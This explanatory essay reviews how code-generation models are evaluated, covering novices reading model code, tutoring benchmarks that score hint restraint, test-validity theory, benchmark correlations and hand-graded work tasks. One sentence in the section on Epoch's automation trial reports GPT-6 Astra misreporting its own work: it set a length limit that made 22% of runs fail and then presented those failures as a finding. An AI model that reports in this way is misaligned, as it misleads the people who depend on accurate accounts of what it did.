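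The students got all three outputs right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. Even when they understood the description, they got the program right only 42% of the time. Eighteen of the 32 reported language features they didn't know, such as list comprehensions (loops inside square brackets) and `[::-1]`, which reverses a string. Thirteen had trouble with library functions such as `join`. One student mistook a function calling itself for an error.

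Many students also trusted the code. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same output for the description and the program when the program didn't do what was described. For `reverseWords`, that would mean answering `["god", "tac"]` both times.

The 32.5% figure is a harsh measure of understanding, because a single wrong prediction out of three fails the task and students did significantly worse on the faulty programs. A model that usually writes correct code would show them fewer faulty programs. The study also did not compare the model's code with code by teachers or other students. Lopez and colleagues' students averaged only 48% on tracing loops in an ordinary exam, so part of the difficulty is reading code of any kind. Zi and colleagues found no clear effect of comments or of loops and recursion, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

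### Scoring an answer for its reader

HumanEval would give full marks to a correct `reverseWords` whether it used a plain loop or a list comprehension. A benchmark for beginners could also check whether the program stays within what the course has taught. This takes the same kind of syntax-tree check as a required feature, with the syllabus as the rule:

```python
import ast

NOT_YET_TAUGHT = (ast.ListComp, ast.Slice, ast.Lambda, ast.Try)

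def too_advanced(source):
    found = {type(n).__name__ for n in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
             if isinstance(n, NOT_YET_TAUGHT)}
    return sorted(found)
```

For the program above, it returns `['ListComp', 'Slice']`. Library functions such as `join` would need a separate list. The score could be the share of programs that pass the tests and for which the check returns an empty list. Length is just as easy to measure. Explanations are harder to measure, and *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models gave C beginners needlessly complex explanations.

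Often the best answer contains no finished program at all. *EduGuard* (2026), a tutoring system for programming, measures how often a model gives the solution away:

L = (answers that reveal too much) / (requests for which the course allows only hints)

A response counts as revealing too much if it contains a complete program, a final answer without reasoning, or all the steps of the assignment. If a model revealed too much in 30 of 200 such requests, L would be 0.15.

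Hints also vary in how much they reveal. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) defines levels by the information a hint may contain. For the faulty `running_sum` that resets its total on every pass, a level 2 hint could show that `[3, 1, 4]` gives `[3, 1, 4]` instead of `[3, 4, 8]`. A level 4 hint could point to the line that sets `total` to 0 but could not suggest moving it. The software rejects any hint that reveals more than its level allows.

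Revealing less is not always better for beginners. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), which covers 215 students and 6,693 submissions, plain-language hints were associated with higher completion rates and faster solutions. Test cases that the student's program failed, which are close to a level 2 hint, had little effect overall. A third of the generated test cases were invalid, but even the valid ones did not reduce the number of further submissions. Students may not have known how to use them.

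### Models as tutors

The most realistic recent test comes from Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*. It consists of 170 questions that students asked in an introductory Python course in 2023–2024. In one, a student computing the distance between two points on the Earth wrote:

```python
math.radians(x1)
```

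The student suspected a mistake in the distance formula but could not see one. One line converts the angle to radians but does not store the result. It should read `x1 = math.radians(x1)`.

An expert wrote a reference answer to every question. A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 5 by how many of the expert's main points it covered. On 100 replies that an expert had also scored, the two gave the same score 55% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time.

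The course staff's original answers averaged 2.93. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.34, and all the latest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic except GPT-5 mini scored higher than the staff. Gemma 27B, an older model that a university can run on its own computers, scored 1.82.

The comparison favours the models somewhat. The staff answered under time pressure, and their average covers only the 134 questions they answered. The researchers also refined the models' instructions on the same 170 questions they used for the final scores. A reply that made all the expert's points might also score well even if it gave away the finished program.

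*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) directly scores models on restraint in helping students. Its 17 questions concern a robot that children aged about 11 to 14 program by joining blocks on a screen. Each answer earns up to two points on each of eight criteria, including accuracy, brevity and, for debugging questions, giving a hint instead of the solution. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers and a person reviewed the scores. The table shows the percentage of points earned by five of the 11 open models.

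| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Brevity | Formatting | Hint, not solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79 | 85 | 53 | 85 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 78 | 82 | 24 | 100 | 69 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 76 | 41 | 65 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 52 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 44 |

Every model had instructions not to give answers away, but gpt-oss nearly always did. The hint scores are based on only eight questions, so small differences between models mean little.

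### Is this still code generation?

Some of these studies measure code generation, while others are closer to measuring teaching. *StudentEval* uses pass@1, as HumanEval does, and changes only who writes the prompt. Whether a program uses features its reader has never met is a property of the program. Tone and restraint, however, are part of teaching. A model that answered every request with a good hint would score zero on HumanEval, so averaging a tutoring score with pass@1 would make no sense.

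Lane and Kageler argue that skill at producing code does not make a model good at teaching it, and point to Qwen3-Coder, which scored far below its two general-purpose relatives. More than half of its 27-point gap to Qwen3.5 comes from brevity and formatting, which are habits of a tool for professional developers and might be easy to change. Its lower accuracy is more serious, but this may be partly because the robot's blocks hardly appear in ordinary training data and because Qwen3-Coder is also the older model, as the version numbers suggest.

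Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026), in *SocraticRepair*, trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to tutor, using artificial conversations in which a tutor asks questions about faulty Python programs. The resulting model asked better questions and gave away solutions much less often than a general-purpose model. The original Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solves 77% of HumanEval, according to *More Than a Score*, but a teacher could not tell from that score which version gives students the answer.

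## What can each kind of score tell us about a model?

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's 77% on HumanEval is good evidence that it can write short Python functions, but almost no evidence about how it would treat a student. Psychologists who study school and personality tests faced this problem long ago. Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not another. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which evaluators write out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion, then look for its weakest step.

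Suppose a company reads that a model solves 90% of HumanEval and concludes that the model can do a junior developer's work. Kane's scheme divides the company's argument into four steps.

1. Scoring: the programs that passed are correct. HumanEval supports this only partly, since GPT-4 lost 12 points when Liu and colleagues added more tests.
2. Generalisation: the model would do about as well on other problems of the same kind. With 164 problems, the margin is nearly 5 points either way, and memorised answers would undermine this step altogether.
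3. Extrapolation: models that do well on such problems also do well at developers' tasks. Nothing in HumanEval supports this, because its functions stand alone.
4. Decision: this level is good enough for the job. That depends on what mistakes cost and who catches them.

Someone who concludes only that the model can write short functions from clear descriptions needs just the first two steps.

### Leaving things out and rewarding the wrong thing

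Messick named two standard ways for a test to fail. The first, construct underrepresentation, means that the test leaves out part of the ability, or construct, that it claims to measure. HumanEval and MBPP have no classes or file handling, as the knowledge-unit study showed, and very little recursion. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reference solutions for both benchmarks average 0.09 recursive functions per task. At most about 15 of HumanEval's 164 problems therefore have a recursive reference solution, although recursion is a standard topic in first-year courses. A model that could not write recursive functions might score just as well, since it could use loops instead.

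The second, construct-irrelevant variance, means that scores depend on something the test was not supposed to measure. Sharifloo and colleagues found an example in the hardest part of BigCodeBench, a benchmark about using Python libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 HumanEval problems and Llama 3.3 70B failed 32, but on the 148 hard BigCodeBench tasks Claude failed 109 and Llama 101. One of those tasks was to write a program that goes through the addresses on a network. Claude failed because it skipped two addresses that networks reserve for special purposes, as a network programmer normally would. Llama passed because it took the prompt literally and included every address.

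Llama's lead of eight tasks is only about one standard error, so it may be luck. The network task still shows how vague instructions combined with strict tests can reward a literal reading over good programming habits.

Whether a factor is relevant depends on the conclusion being drawn from the score. A long-winded reply has no bearing on whether a model can write correct functions, but it matters if the model is tutoring twelve-year-olds. An autograder that gives zero for a misplaced space measures something irrelevant to problem solving, but correct spacing may be exactly what a lesson on formatting output is meant to teach.

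### How often benchmark authors make the argument

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

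Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Of the papers, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

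The individual percentages are rough because the reviewers did not always agree. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, the average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.524. For a yes-or-no question, this means two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

About 25 of the benchmarks (5.7%) in Bean and colleagues' review cover code generation. HumanEval and MBPP are probably not among them, because both came out as company papers and the review covers only conference proceedings. The review's eight recommendations are still easy to apply to HumanEval.

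| Recommendation | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Chen and colleagues name comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics, but give one score for all four |
| Measure only that | A chat model can lose points because of how it formats its reply |
| Choose representative tasks | The team wrote the problems without first defining what they should be a sample of |
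| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, since the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Writing problems by hand helped at first, but they have been public since 2021 |
| Use statistics to compare models | Pass@k has an unbiased formula, but 164 problems leave wide margins |
| Analyse the errors | Later researchers did most of this |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The paper defends scoring by tests better than it defends the choice of tasks |

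Error analysis can show whether a model's failures reflect the abilities a benchmark is meant to test. Sharifloo and colleagues tested six models on HumanEval and found only one problem that none of them solved. The task is to decide whether a string of square brackets contains one complete pair nested inside another. The models treated it as the familiar problem of checking whether brackets balance, and their code stopped as soon as it reached a closing bracket inside an open one. That gives the wrong answer on `[[]`, where the outer bracket never closes. The models misread the question, and reading the question correctly is part of what HumanEval is meant to test.

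Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring school mathematics, but find its validity less clear when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning. Calling HumanEval a software-development benchmark overextends its results in much the same way.

These problems persist in newer benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed in its latest reviews. It could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

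### Representative of what?

Bean and colleagues ask for representative tasks, and which tasks are representative depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The 30 professional projects in the knowledge-unit study use networking, databases and concurrency, so a benchmark for professional work should include these topics. A first-semester course usually covers none of these, so a benchmark for that course would be worse if it included them.

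The way people choose tasks also affects what a score can show. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score doesn't show that a model can cope with awkward ones. Teachers similarly choose exercises that a beginner can finish in an hour with last week's material, so even a representative sample of a course's exercises is a biased sample of programming work.

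Even developers' benchmarks differ in what they are meant to measure. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise rival benchmarks for choosing industries by their share of the economy. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. These omissions would be a fault in a survey of the whole economy, which GDPx does not claim to be.

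Once evaluators have chosen a course or type of project as the target, they mostly need to list what it contains, decide how much each part counts, and draw tasks from it at random. Dingle and Kruliš came fairly close to this by starting from everything in Charles University's autograder. Their 559 exercises represent programming there, but that doesn't establish how far the results carry over to a university with different courses.

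### Ranking, level and prediction

People use scores to rank models, to state how good a model is, and to predict how it will do on other tasks. A benchmark can be good for one of these uses and poor for the others.

Only tasks on which models differ help to rank them. In Sharifloo and colleagues' study of six models, every model solved 113 of HumanEval's 164 problems and no model solved one of the others, so the remaining 50 decided the order. The models differed on 58 of 378 problems in MBPP and 97 of 175 in LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench therefore separates these models better, with about as many tasks as HumanEval. Faulty tests do little harm to a ranking if they affect every model equally. But we cannot tell from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough.

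A score needs a reference point to show a model's level. ChatGPT's 31.01 out of 33 on the Tartu exam can be compared with the students' average of 26.9. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, has no such reference point. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it says that an index value on its own is abstract. To make the values concrete, it publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at each index level. Index values can also differ between publications. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter, so a two-point lead on the index means little.

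We can use a score to predict a model's success elsewhere only if we have evidence that the two are correlated for similar models. Phi-1's HumanEval score, for example, was a poor guide to how it handled students' prompts.

### The case that the choice of benchmark hardly matters

If almost all benchmark scores rise and fall together, the dispute over course exercises and HumanEval matters much less, because either would give nearly the same results. There is fairly strong evidence that scores do move together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

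Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for a set of hard science questions to 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, with SWE-bench Verified at 0.23. The second component captured barely more variation than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top models were all versions of Claude, hence the title.

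Benchmarks with different labels do not necessarily measure different things either. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, two with different labels often ranked the models as similarly as two with the same label. Benchmarks labelled "educational" and "software development" might therefore measure the same thing.

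Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives success at everything, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not automatically excel at advanced mathematics.

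### The case that it does matter

Even with a correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks can often rank models differently. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks in the same category would rank about one in five pairs of models in opposite orders, and two from different categories about one in four. Rankings differ most often for models of similar strength, which are the ones buyers compare.

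The correlation is probably also too high for this purpose. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark whose models range from 2019 to 2025 will agree with almost any other, because newer models score higher on all of them. The component analysis fills in missing scores from the most similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are. It also covers only benchmarks from 2023 onwards, so it leaves out HumanEval and MBPP. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier analysis of this kind found three components and another found only one.

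If the agreement between scores depended on where developers invest, it would also break down on tasks they had little reason to invest in. They probably put less commercial effort into getting models to follow a teacher's rule against loops, or to give a hint instead of a program, than into getting them to repair software.

Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's scoring format can matter more than its subject, since results from some benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than results from benchmarks of the same concept. This fits the CSEPrompts results, where the models ranked in the same order across the coding sets but in a different order on the multiple-choice questions.

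Their study also contains a method that could settle whether course exercises measure something different. It uses a standard model from testing theory, in which the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Researchers can test whether a single ability explains models' results on two benchmarks by hiding a fifth of the results and fitting the rest twice, once with one ability per model and once with a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. If separate abilities predict the hidden results no better, one ability is enough to explain both benchmarks. Running this on HumanEval and a set of course exercises would test Raihan and colleagues' claim directly, though it would need many more than their eight models.

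### Two models level on the index, 17 points apart by hand

The sharpest recent example of disagreement comes from Epoch AI, which gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. People grade the results against the standard they would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in the October 2026 round, which had 11 tasks. The benchmark index also gave the two models similar scores.

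In November the index had their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly level again. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that graders gave Fable 5.2 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

Seventeen points is a large gap, but with only 11 tasks, a gap of about 60 points on three of them would be enough to produce it. Other evidence points the same way, at least for programming. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model overall on GDPx but poor at software engineering. A model's average score can therefore hide a weakness that matters to a software company.

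Hong, Burnham and Bye also warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and an employee who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The score also excludes a simple chart-making task, which the team dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

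The Remote Labor Index is stricter because it gives no partial credit. Human judges compare a model's work on a whole freelance project with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the model does at least as well. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The difference between 65% and 15.8% is partly due to the tasks and partly due to the scoring.

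### A hundred versions of one problem

Hand grading is slow and expensive. For short programs, there is a cheaper way to check whether a pass reflects a general skill. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, replace each problem with a template. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from index p1 to index p2, including both ends. With 1 and 8 filled in, a correct answer is:

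```python
def sum_even_ints_inclusive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers[1:9]:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

A Python slice excludes its end index, so this one has to stop at 9, and writing 8 is an easy mistake. A model that understands the problem should also solve the version with 100 and 200. All the versions of a template form a question neighbourhood.

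Honarvar and colleagues' benchmark, Turbulence, has 60 templates with 100 versions each. A correct answer has to pass fixed tests and match a reference solution on random inputs. Each of 22 models answered every version five times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 1.32 million answers. For each neighbourhood, meaning the 100 versions of one template, they calculate the share of all answers that are correct (accuracy), the share of versions with at least one correct answer (potential), and the share of versions where all five answers are correct (consistency).

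The three scores separate models that pass@1 would treat as equal. Take two imaginary models and only four versions of a problem:

| | Correct answers out of five, by version | Accuracy | Potential | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

Model A reliably solves three versions of the problem but cannot solve the fourth, while model B can solve all four but not reliably. A would probably have received full marks on a benchmark with only one version, with a one-in-four chance of receiving zero.

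The strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 0.95. But 9 to 14 of the 60 neighbourhoods were outliers, with scores far from the model's usual level. Honarvar and colleagues argue that all the versions in a neighbourhood should be equally hard, so solving only some of them suggests a gap in the model's reasoning or training data.

That assumption does not always hold. One version asks for all the elements between index 0 and index 1, excluding both, so the right answer is always an empty list. A careful person might hesitate over that too. After two experienced programmers tried the templates, the team reworded 10 and corrected the tests for another 10. The models date from about 2024, and current ones probably have fewer gaps.

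A neighbourhood is still a good defence against memorised answers, since a solution for 1 and 8 fails for 100 and 200. It supports the second step in Kane's scheme, from one problem to others like it, but not the third, because solving every version of the even-number problem doesn't show that a model can write a class or read other people's code.

### Evidence for four common claims

Each of the claims below needs its own evidence, and HumanEval contributes a different amount to each. Tests of whether a model knows Python's semantics should use Python's ordinary rules, because swapped operators also test whether the model can suppress a habit. The most relevant evidence that a model helps novices is how well they later program on their own, since a model could answer every question well and still leave its students unable to write a loop without it. This is also the hardest evidence to collect.

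| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a high HumanEval score adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Can solve first-year exercises" | Pass@1 on exercises drawn from a named syllabus, in several versions each, with checks for required features and students' results for comparison | A good deal for short functions, nothing for classes or files |
| "Knows Python's semantics" | Correct predictions of outputs, intermediate values and errors for unfamiliar programs, without running them, and correct answers about rules such as variable scope | A weak hint, and hardly any if the model trained on similar exercises |
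| "Can maintain a project" | A series of changes to existing multi-file projects that pass sound tests, follow the project's rules and satisfy the people who look after it | Very little beyond basic competence in Python |
| "Can help a novice" | Accurate, readable replies to real novices' questions, hints where the course wants hints, and better unaided work by the students afterwards | Some assurance that the model can solve the exercise, nothing about how it explains it |
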